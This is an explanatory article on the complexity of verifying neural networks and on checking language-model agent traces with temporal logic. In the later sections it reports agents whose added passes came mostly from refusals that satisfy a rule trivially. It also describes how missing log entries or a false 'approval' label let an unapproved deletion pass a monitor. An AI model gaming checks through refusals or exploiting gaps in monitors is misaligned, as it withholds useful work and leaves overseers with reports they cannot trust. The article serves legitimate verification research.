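# The computational complexity of verifying neural network behaviour

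## What is verified, and what a complexity class says about it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. It differs from testing, in which engineers run the system on examples and check the outputs. Computer scientists developed it for circuits and ordinary programs and later extended it to neural networks. Computational complexity theory studies how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Together, the two fields describe how much computing it takes to prove that an AI system behaves as specified, and when no amount of computing will produce the proof.

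Verification can prove only the properties in a formal specification, and for many tasks nobody can write that specification. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) give the example of an image classifier for animals. Formally defining which pictures show a dog would be extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Narrower properties are easier to specify. For example, robustness holds if no small change to an input changes the answer, and a form of fairness holds if a network that assigns credit ignores certain sensitive features.

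### Three things to verify

The simplest object to verify is a network treated as a function from input to output. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function to the result, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Bollig compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The weights in the first are all 1, −1 or 0, and it computes the larger of its two inputs exactly, because $\max(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1-x_2,0)+x_2$. The second has weights such as 0.33 and −0.1, and it is much less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to approximate the maximum.

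Suppose an assistant that tidies a computer's disk uses one of these networks to limit which files it deletes without asking. The network takes two warning scores between 0 and 100, one for how hard a file would be to replace and one for how recently someone opened it. The assistant deletes the file without asking only if the output is below 10. A reasonable specification is that the output is at least 10 whenever either score is at least 10.

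The exact network meets this, as the equation above proves. The rough network passes some obvious tests: scores of 10 and 0 give 10.853, and scores of 0 and 10 give 10.042. But scores of 10 and 10 are a counterexample, because they give 9.994 and the file is lost. The failing inputs form two thin slivers that meet near that corner and fill about 1/750,000 of the square of possible scores. A tester who drew scores at random would probably need hundreds of thousands of draws to find a failing input.

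A second kind of object is a system that applies such a function repeatedly. Suppose the assistant has 60 bits of memory, in which it records, among other things, which files the user has agreed to delete. At each step it reads a request and its memory, acts, and writes a new memory. The specification now covers whole runs and requires that the assistant never delete a file before the user has confirmed the deletion. A wrong note at step 5 can lead to a violation at step 900. Bollig treats networks in this role as controllers in reactive systems, and calls their verification particularly challenging because the specifications combine time with arithmetic, as in "whenever the variable reaches the threshold, it soon falls back below it". A trace is the finite record of one run, with its states, inputs and actions.

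The third object is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the rewards count. Suppose that deleting a file earns 1 point for the freed space, but the user turns out to need 2% of such files, and deleting one of those carries a penalty of 100 points. Deleting at once then earns −1 on average. If the assistant asks first, with a penalty of 0.2, and the user always answers correctly, the average is 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78. Leaving the file alone earns 0, so the best policy is to ask. Three options are easy to compare, but a realistic assistant has an enormous number of situations and a choice in each.

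Verification questions differ mostly by a single word, such as "this", "some", "all" or "best". Reading the trace once is enough to tell whether this run broke the rule. Determining whether some input breaks it requires a search, though finding one such input settles the question. No single run can show that all runs obey the rule, and showing that a policy is the best requires comparing it with every other policy. The "some" and "all" questions are equivalent, since all inputs are safe exactly when no input is unsafe, but an unsafe input can be much easier to demonstrate than safety. Anyone can check the counterexample (10, 10) with a pocket calculator, while a proof that no counterexample exists may have no short form.

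### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a system and a specification and returns a verdict. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) sort verdicts by the kind of guarantee they provide. With a Boolean guarantee, the verifier either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample. An approximate guarantee bounds the behaviour from one side, and an "anytime" version bounds it from both sides, with the bounds tightening as the verifier runs. All of these require a mathematical proof. When a proof can't be obtained, a statistical guarantee quantifies the possible error.

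A *sound* verifier never calls an unsafe system safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A *complete* verifier is a sound one that, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "NP-complete", which appears below.

A more useful verifier can be sound and still fail to prove a true property, as the exact network shows. Suppose the first score ranges from 10 to 100 and the second from 0 to 100, and the verifier computes the range of each unit separately. The units for $\max(x_1-x_2,0)$ and $\max(x_2,0)$ each range from 0 to 100, and the third stays at 0, so the verifier bounds the output between 0 and 200. Since 0 is below 10, it has to return "unknown", although the property is true. The bound is loose because the separate ranges don't reflect that both units depend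 on the same $x_2$. A complete verifier would split the problem into cases. Where $x_1 \ge x_2$, the output is $x_1$, which is at least 10, and where $x_1 < x_2$, the output is $x_2$, which is larger than $x_1$ and so also above 10. These two cases complete the proof, but the number of cases can double with each additional unit.

### The classes

Complexity theorists measure the size $n$ of a problem by the number of bits needed to write it down. Here that includes the network or program and the specification. They sort yes-or-no questions by the resources, such as time and memory, that a machine may use to answer them. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, and "exponential" means bounded by 2 to the power of a polynomial in $n$, such as $2^n$. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million and $2^n$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

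| Class | What the machine may use | A question of this kind about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Did this recorded run delete an unconfirmed file? |
| NP | Polynomial time, plus a short certificate, free of charge, whenever the answer is yes | Do some scores make the brake fail? |
| coNP | The same, but with the certificate for the answer no | Does the brake hold for all scores? |
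| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Polynomial time to check a "some" followed by an "all", or the reverse | Is there some phrase that triggers a deletion in all requests of a given length? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, any amount of time | Can some sequence of requests, however long, lead to an unconfirmed deletion? |
| EXPTIME | Exponential time | With $n$ bits of state, does some policy earn at least 1,000 points within the horizon? |
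| NEXPTIME | Exponential time, plus an exponentially long certificate for yes | Do the memory states fall into three groups such that no step stays inside a group? |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory | Do two log formats, in a notation with a shorthand for "twice in a row", allow the same logs? |

NP, the class that people most often misread, does not stand for "not polynomial". Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300, but given the names, a checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs. The certificate here is the list of names, and for the brake it is a pair of scores.

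At the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a certificate exists but is hard to check. For example, someone who proposes a trigger phrase must still show that it works in every request, which is a coNP question. Higher levels add more alternations of "some" and "all", and PSPACE allows any number of them. Games have this structure, because a player wants some move that leaves a good next move after all possible replies, and so on.

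Each class in the table contains P and every class above it, except that neither NP nor coNP is known to contain the other. Undecidable problems lie outside all of these classes, because no algorithm answers them correctly in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program ever halts. If the assistant could run arbitrary programs with unlimited disk space, whether it ever deletes a file would also be undecidable.

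### Reductions, hardness and completeness

An algorithm is enough to place a problem in a class, but proving that the problem is hard requires a claim about all algorithms, including those nobody has thought of. The standard tool for this is the reduction, a fast translation that turns each instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B would then let us solve A quickly by translating it first, so if A is hard, B must be at least as hard.

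In the problem 3-SAT, the input is a formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)", with any number of such clauses, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. For any such formula, we can build an assistant whose request form has one tick box per variable and which deletes a file exactly when the ticked and unticked boxes make the formula true. Some request makes this assistant delete the file if and only if the formula has a solution. A program that could quickly find such a request for any rule-based assistant would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The same idea works for ReLU networks, but the construction takes more work because weighted sums have to reproduce "and", "or" and "not".

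A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. Stephen Cook proved in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently soon after, that satisfiability of formulas is NP-complete. Reductions can be chained, so reducing 3-SAT to a problem is enough to show that the problem is NP-hard. Tens of thousands of problems have turned out to be NP-complete, as Fortnow recounts, so either all of them have a fast method or none does. Verification tasks fall into different classes in the table. Finding an input that makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete, checking all runs of a system over time is PSPACE-complete or harder, and finding the best policy can be EXPTIME-complete.

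### Which separations have a proof

Proving a problem complete for a class shows that it lies outside a smaller class only if the two classes differ. Some classes have been proved to differ. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that machines with sufficiently more time can solve more problems, and together with Philip Lewis they proved the same for memory. The proof uses a program that takes the description of any faster program, simulates that program on its own description and returns the opposite answer, so it disagrees with each faster program on at least one input. It follows that P differs from EXPTIME and that PSPACE differs from EXPSPACE. An EXPTIME-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm.

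P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. P and EXPTIME are known to differ, so at least one of these containments must be strict, but nobody has proved which. It is an assumption that P differs from NP, and also that P differs from PSPACE. The assumption about PSPACE is safer, because it follows from the one about NP and could hold even if P equals NP.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes the two differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with him, explains why he shares that belief in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One reason is that many people have tried and failed to solve NP-complete problems quickly. He finds it more compelling that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every other problem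 in NP.

OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one such belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It held that 3-SAT on $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$, and researchers used it to show how slow an algorithm had to be, not merely that it was slower than polynomial. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method, found by an internal research model without human input, whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. Lower bounds that assume the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

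The NP-hardness results still hold, because the new running time is far above any polynomial. The method also does not extend to every problem in NP. For example, it gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

A month later both companies proved a statement that complexity theorists had long regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP: the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a matrix, has no polynomial-size circuits made of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, compared with 97% before the October refutation and 95% after it. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt a proof "is not far". He and Fortnow disagree about when a proof will come, but hardly at all about whether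 P ≠ NP is true. Verification results that assume P ≠ NP are conditional, but few specialists think that assumption is false.

### How the input is written changes the class

Everything above measures computing resources against $n$, the length of the description, but the same system can have descriptions of very different lengths. The assistant's 60 bits of memory allow $2^{60}$ states, about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$. If a tool receives the list of all states and the steps between them, it can look for a path to a bad state in time roughly proportional to the length of the list, so the problem is in P. If it receives the program that runs the assistant, which may fit on a page, the same question is PSPACE-complete, because $n is now the length of the program, which is far shorter than the list. A description that can be exponentially shorter than the list of states, such as a circuit, a program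 or a neural network, is called a *succinct representation*. Nearly every system that people want to verify is described this way.

Visiting all $2^{60}$ states at a billion per second takes about 36 years. With ten more bits of memory, it takes about 37,000 years. A search that stores one bit for each visited state also needs about 144 petabytes of storage for $2^{60}$ states.

The problem is in PSPACE because a program can solve it with little memory. To find out whether state $s$ can lead to state $t$, the program tries every possible halfway state $m$ and checks whether $s$ leads to $m$ and $m$ leads to $t$, each within half the number of steps. It checks each half the same way. After 60 halvings only single steps remain, and the program never holds more than about three states per level, or 10,800 bits in all (less than 1.5 kilobytes). However, the search can take something like $2^{3660}$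 steps. As far as anyone knows, limiting a program to polynomial memory is much less restrictive than limiting it to polynomial time.

Numbers raise the same issue. A horizon of $2^{40}$ steps takes 41 digits in binary, but over a trillion marks in unary, which uses one mark per step. The same step-by-step simulation algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time if the input gives the horizon in unary and in exponential time if it gives it in binary. Network weights also need an encoding. Bollig assumes that each weight is a fraction with its numerator and denominator in binary, so 1.03, or 103/100, takes seven bits for each part.

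So a problem is sometimes in a high complexity class because its input is written compactly. A problem that is exponentially hard when the horizon is written in binary may be manageable for an assistant that never runs for more than a thousand steps. Conversely, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states may still be impractical if there are too many states.

### What a worst-case result says about one network

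These classes describe the worst case over infinitely many inputs. If P ≠ NP, then for every complete verifier of ReLU networks and every polynomial, there is a network and a specification on which the verifier's running time exceeds that polynomial. The theorem does not establish how common such networks are or whether anyone would train one.

A complexity class implies nothing about a single network with a single specification. The correct answer is either yes or no, so one of two short programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives it immediately. The difficulty is knowing which program is right, and no complexity class measures that for a single question. The exact brake took one line to prove safe, and a few multiplications showed that the rough one was unsafe, although both belong to a family for which the general problem is NP-complete. Fortnow makes the point for the whole class, writing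 that P could differ from NP while existing solvers "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

Fast-sounding results need the same caution. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that OpenAI's version of the new 3-SAT algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying every assignment until there are at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe has around $2^{266}$ atoms. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicted that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

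A hardness theorem does rule out a single procedure that is sound, complete and fast on every network. Anyone who builds a verifier therefore has to choose a compromise. The verifier can run for a very long time on some inputs, return "unknown", accept only networks of a restricted shape, or allow a small probability of error. Huang and colleagues reported in 2018 that verifiers could handle small networks exactly or larger ones approximately, while testing could handle the networks then in use but didn't provide a proof. One has to measure how well a complete verifier performs on the networks people actually train.

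## Checking one recorded run

Checking a single run takes little computation because it involves no search. For a network treated as a function, one run is a forward pass. The pass uses each weight once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the network. The rough brake network needs nine multiplications and a few additions.

For a system that acts over time, the checker only has to read the trace, not run the system. The computation required depends on the lengths of the trace and the specification, not on the size of the system, which could have 60 bits of memory or a trillion weights.

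### A language for rules about runs

Such specifications are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. An LTL formula is built from atomic propositions, which are true or false at each step. For the disk assistant, let $d$ mean "the assistant deletes a file" and $a$ mean "the user approves deletion". "Not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "or" ($\vee$) combine propositions, and temporal operators refer to later steps.

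Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end, whereas a log has a last step. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied the version for finite traces. On a trace of $n$ steps, the operators have these meanings at step $i$:

- $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ ("next") holds if there is a step $i+1$ and $\varphi$ holds there.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") holds if $\psi$ holds at some step $j$ with $i \le j \le n$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $j-1$.
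- $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually") holds if $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ or later.
- $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ ("always") holds if $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $n$.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{W}\,\psi$ ("weak until") holds if $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ or $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ holds.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1. Under the definition above, the rule "a log entry follows every deletion", or $\mathbf{G}(\neg d \vee \mathbf{X}\,\mathit{log})$, fails on any trace that ends with a deletion. Some versions of the logic add a weak "next" that is true at the last step, and the same trace can pass if the rule uses that instead.

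The rule "no deletion until an approval" is similarly ambiguous. Written as $\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,a$, it requires an approval at some point, so a run with no deletions and no approvals breaks it. Most people probably mean $\neg d\,\mathbf{W}\,a$, which permits that run.

### Filling in the table

The checking algorithm relies on the fact that "until" at one step depends only on that step and the next:

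$$\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi \;\equiv\; \psi \vee (\varphi \wedge \mathbf{X}(\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi)).$$

Roşu and Havelund (2001), in *Synthesizing Dynamic Programming Algorithms from Linear Temporal Logic Formulae*, turned such equations into a program that fills in a table from the last step back to the first, with one row for each part of the formula and one column for each step. In the trace below, the assistant asks for permission, then deletes one file before the user replies and another afterwards.

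| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | lists files | asks user | deletes | user approves | deletes | reports |
| $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\neg d$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\neg d\,\mathbf{W}\,a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To fill in the last row, the program assumes a 1 beyond the end of the trace, because no deletion can occur there. Step 6 has neither an approval nor a deletion, so it copies the 1 to its right. Step 5 has a deletion and no approval, which gives 0. The approval at step 4 gives 1 whatever comes later. The deletion at step 3 gives 0, and steps 2 and 1 copy that 0 from the right. The 0 at step 1 means that the run broke the rule. The row for $\mathbf{U}$ starts from a 0 beyond the end and differs only at step 6. If the approval had come at step 3 and the first deletion at step 4,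 both rows would have a 1 at step 1.

For a log with $n$ steps and a formula with $m$ parts, the program fills in $n \cdot m$ entries. It needs only the current column and the one to its right, so Roşu and Havelund give its working memory as $2m$ bits. For a formula with 20 parts and a million-step log, the program fills in 20 million entries and uses 40 bits of memory besides the log itself. The method in *Efficient Offline Monitoring of Linear Temporal Logic with Bit Vectors* (2020) packs each row into machine words, and it processed millions of events per second.

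Working backwards requires a finished log, so a monitor that gives warnings during the run has to read the events in order. Havelund and Rosu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, generate such monitors from formulas that refer to the past instead of the future, again with linear time and constant memory. The deletion rule becomes "at every deletion, an approval has already occurred", and the monitor needs only one bit to record whether an approval has occurred.

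### Checking in parallel

The table method goes through the trace one step at a time, and for years nobody knew whether many processors could do much better. In *LTL Path Checking is Efficiently Parallelizable*, Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2009) proved that they can by placing the problem in the class AC¹(logDCFL). This class lies inside NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a power of $\log n$. Most complexity theorists believe that the P-complete problems, the hardest in P, are outside NC, which would make checking a trace easier than those problems.

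The proof treats each temporal operator as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that can be drawn on paper without crossing wires. Fast parallel methods for such circuits already existed, but in the circuit for a whole formula, some wires may have to cross. The algorithm therefore keeps a tree of small circuits and merges an operator with its arguments as soon as one argument has known values. Each round removes a fixed share of the tree, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the formula's size. The full version, *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (Kuhtz and Finkbeiner, 2012), extends the result to past operators and to bounded ones such as "within 10 steps".

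Small changes to the problem can remove this advantage. *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (Bundala and Ouaknine, 2013) showed that allowing "exclusive or" in formulas makes the problem P-complete. Compressing the log has a larger effect. *Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words* (2014) reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the log is given as a straight-line program, which uses rules to build long sequences out of shorter ones.

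### What an unfinished run can settle

A monitor has access only to the beginning of a run. Sometimes that is enough to establish a violation. After an unapproved deletion, nothing the assistant does later can make the run comply with $\neg d\,\mathbf{W}\,a$. Runtime-verification researchers call such a beginning a bad prefix. "Never" rules have bad prefixes, but no finite beginning proves that such a rule will hold forever. A finite beginning can prove an "eventually" rule but not refute it. For example, a report satisfies the rule "the assistant eventually reports to the user", but a missing report doesn't violate it while the run can still continue. The rule "every request eventually gets an answer" can remain undecided indefinitely, because a new request may always arrive and an old one may still get its answer. Adding a deadline, such as 10 steps, makes this rule refutable.

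Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, built a monitor with three verdicts: violated, satisfied, and neither yet. After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. A step with neither a deletion nor an approval leaves $\neg d\,\mathbf{W}\,a$ unchanged, an approval turns it into "true", and an unapproved deletion turns it into "false".

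The rewriting is sound if the monitor correctly identifies which propositions hold at each step, but it sometimes detects a violation late. For example, no run can satisfy the rule "eventually send a report and never send a report", but the monitor returns "neither yet" until a report is sent. To catch every such case immediately, the monitor would have to decide whether some run could satisfy the remaining formula. De Giacomo and Vardi showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete, like checking all runs of a system. Alamdari and colleagues accept late detection because such formulas rarely occur in practice.

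### Checking the traces of language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, and the log of these calls is a trace. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks traces with a form of LTL that also allows "for every" and "there is" over values in the trace. A rule can then require, for example, that every file the agent opens is eventually closed. A run's score is the weighted share of rules it satisfies. The checker can also check each proposed tool call before the agent executes it, but it checks "eventually" rules only when the run ends.

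Their benchmark has 12 task patterns, such as nested loops and branching on a result, at five levels of difficulty. The tools do simple arithmetic, so a program can generate each task's correct trace and rules. Seven models each did 360 runs in each of three settings: alone, with a warning that blocks a rule-breaking call unless the model immediately repeats it, and with blocks that end the run after repeated violations.

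| Model | Correct answers, alone | Full call order respected, alone | Score alone | Score with warnings | Score with forced stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
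| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 11.1% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always got the right answer but rarely made the calls in the required order, which a test of only the final answers would not have revealed. Warnings helped five of the seven models, but forced stops lowered the scores of three, since a model can't recover from a mistake after its run has ended.

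Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a training reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model's accuracy on task patterns absent from its training rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. The score can overstate how safe a run is, because a run that satisfies 19 of 20 equally weighted rules gets 0.95 even if the broken rule is the one against unapproved deletions.

Many developers instead give the log to a language model and ask whether the agent followed the rules. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with a method in which a language model only labels the events at each step and their monitor checks the formula. The logs came from agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal in a text game or carried out a simulated science task. In all three environments, small models used as labellers did better than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the true labels for every step did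 not reliably improve their results, so their difficulty lay largely in tracking the order of events.

A second experiment used artificial logs in which the labels were obvious. For the rule "A happens, and B happens later", smaller models began to make mistakes when the two events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000. Frontier models handled that rule well but got worse with distance on a formula with 16 branching sequences of events. Adding more rules or more facts per step also reduced accuracy.

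The comparison somewhat favours the monitor. The correct verdicts came from the same monitor with perfect labels, so the monitor could lose points only through labelling errors. The judges in the first experiment were models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may do better. The models in the second experiment had no tools, but a judge that can run code could write the table-filling program itself in a few lines.

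### How a correct check can mislead

A log can satisfy the formula even when the assistant did something the user meant to forbid. The formula $\neg d\,\mathbf{W}\,a$ doesn't tie the approval to a particular file, so a single approval permits every later deletion. Repeating the rule for each file fixes this but makes the formula longer, and a rule that compares pairs of files expands into a million copies for 1,000 files. The formula also misses an assistant that overwrites a file with blanks, unless overwriting counts as deletion. Some requirements, such as treating two users' files alike, compare pairs of runs, so no LTL formula on one trace can express them.

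People who know what they want often can't write it as a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that learns the formula by proposing short traces, which a user marks as acceptable or not. In tests with a simulated user, the program recovered all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate. It needed, on average, fewer than seven answers beyond ten initial traces. Real users may make mistakes that the simulated user did not.

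A run can also satisfy a formula trivially. Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule that every name in an agent's answer must appear in some tool output. When they told the agents to answer only from retrieved evidence, more runs passed, but for the larger models most of the additional passes were refusals, which contain no names to check.

Missing log entries can reverse a verdict. If the log in the six-step example lacks step 3, perhaps because a background script did the deletion, the remaining five steps satisfy the rule and the checker misses the violation. If the user approved the deletion by telephone, the approval isn't in the log, and the checker reports a violation that never happened.

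Labels from a fallible model have the same effect. In the experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, labelling accuracy was 77–79% for the trucks, 87–99% for cooking and 98–99% for the science task. Even at 99% accuracy, a 100-step run with two labels per step has only about a 13% chance of having no labelling errors, if the errors are independent. One false "approval" near the start would excuse every later deletion. AgentLTL mostly avoids this problem because the log already contains the name and arguments of each tool call.

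Even a perfect check of a complete log covers only the run that was logged. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a demonstration in which three agents together greet a user and report the weather. None of the ten runs of a two-line conversation broke a rule when Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled all three roles, but some of the ten did when a much smaller model filled two of them. The checker worked in both cases, but ten clean runs are weak evidence about the next one, because a system that fails in 5% of runs still has a 60% chance of passing ten in a row. All ten runs also used the same two lines of input, so they provide no evidence about how the system handles other requests.

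## Searching for an input that makes a network fail

A verifier has to search all untested inputs to find out how a network handles them. For ReLU networks, this search is NP-complete.

### Reachability and robustness

An instance of the reachability problem consists of a ReLU network and two lists of linear inequalities, one for the allowed inputs and one for the outputs of interest. All weights and coefficients are rational numbers. The question is whether some allowed input produces one of those outputs. The second list usually describes the bad outputs, so a "yes" answer means that the network can fail.

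For the rough brake network, the first list could require both scores to be between 0 and 100 and the first score to be at least 10, while the second list requires an output below 10. Files whose second score is at least 10 need a separate query, because the inequalities in a list are joined by "and", not "or".

Robustness around a data point is the complement of reachability. Suppose each pixel of an image may change by at most $\varepsilon$. The allowed images then form a box, which linear inequalities can describe. An adversarial example is an image in this box that changes the network's answer. If the network picks the highest of ten class outputs, a verifier can search for an adversarial example with nine reachability queries, one for each wrong class. The network is robust at this image exactly when all nine answers are "no".

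Bollig defines robustness for a whole set of inputs at once, which suits a finite set of images better than a continuous region. If a connected region contains inputs of two classes, the network's answer has to change somewhere inside it, and the network does not meet the definition there.

### A short certificate for failure

To place reachability in NP, one needs a short certificate for every "yes", and the obvious one is the failing input. But inputs are real numbers, and it isn't obvious that a network with failing inputs always has one that takes few digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, avoid this difficulty by using the activation pattern, the list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. The check has four steps:

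1. Guess one bit for each unit, 1 for on and 0 for off.
2. Replace each unit $y=\max(0,s)$, where $s$ is its weighted sum, with linear constraints. If the unit is on, they are $s\ge 0$ and $y=s$. If it is off, they are $s\le 0$ and $y=0$.
3. Add the inequalities for the allowed inputs and the bad outputs. The result is a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities.
4. Solve the linear program, which takes polynomial time, and accept if it has a solution.

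Any solution contains a failing input, because the constraints force each unit to output exactly what a ReLU would. Conversely, every failing input produces an activation pattern, and guessing that pattern succeeds.

The rough brake network is small enough for this to be done by hand. Its units compute $u_1=\max(0,\,0.33x_1+0.2x_2)$, $u_2=\max(0,\,-0.1x_1+1.13x_2)$ and $u_3=\max(0,\,1.03x_1-1.03x_2)$, and its output is $0.24u_1+0.84u_2+0.97u_3+0.07$. Only three of the eight on/off patterns need checking. The first unit is always on because scores are never negative. The second can be off only when $x_1$ is much larger than $x_2$, which turns the third on.

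| Units that are on | Scores with this pattern | Output | Lowest output if either score is at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $x_1\le x_2$ | $-0.0048x_1+0.9972x_2+0.07$ | 9.994, at (10, 10) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $0.0885x_1\le x_2\le x_1$ | $0.9943x_1-0.0019x_2+0.07$ | 9.994, at (10, 10) |
| 1 and 3 | $x_2\le 0.0885x_1$ | $1.0783x_1-0.9511x_2+0.07$ | 10.011, at (10, 0.885) |

These three linear programs find the counterexample and also show how to repair the brake. No file with a score of 10 or more gets an output below 9.994, so the brake would be safe if the assistant deleted files only for outputs below 9.99.

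A network with $k$ ReLU units can have up to $2^k$ on-or-off patterns, which is about a million for 20 units and $2\times10^{90}$ for 300. Sälzer and Lange point out that if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, reachability takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. The difficulty therefore comes from the on-or-off choices. Their journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also shows that if any failing input exists, there is one with polynomially many digits, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length.

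### Building a network from a formula

Membership in NP is an upper bound on the difficulty of reachability. Translating 3-SAT into reachability shows that it is also NP-hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a compact translation, which turns a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a network with $n$ inputs and $4n+2m+1$ units. The network's output counts the satisfied clauses.

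Each variable $a$ has one input $z_a$, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Two units measure how strongly the input supports "$a$", and two more measure how strongly it supports "not $a$":

$$\alpha_a = 2\max(0,z_a-\tfrac12)-2\max(0,z_a-1)$$

$$\alpha_{\neg a} = 2\max(0,\tfrac12-z_a)-2\max(0,-z_a)$$

The value of $\alpha_a$ is 0 up to $z_a=\tfrac12$, rises to 1 at $z_a=1$ and stays there. The value of $\alpha_{\neg a}$ is its mirror image. For each clause, the network adds the values for the clause's three literals and uses two units to cap the sum $s$ at 1 by computing $\max(0,s)-\max(0,s-1)$. The last unit adds the capped sums.

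The formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c)" has three variables and two clauses, so its network has $12+4+1=17$ units. Some inputs give these results:

| Input $(a,b,c)$ | Sum for the first clause | Sum for the second clause | Output after capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $(0,0,0)$ | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0.9,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

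The reachability query is whether the output can be at least $m$, which is 2 here. The first input produces such an output and also satisfies the formula.

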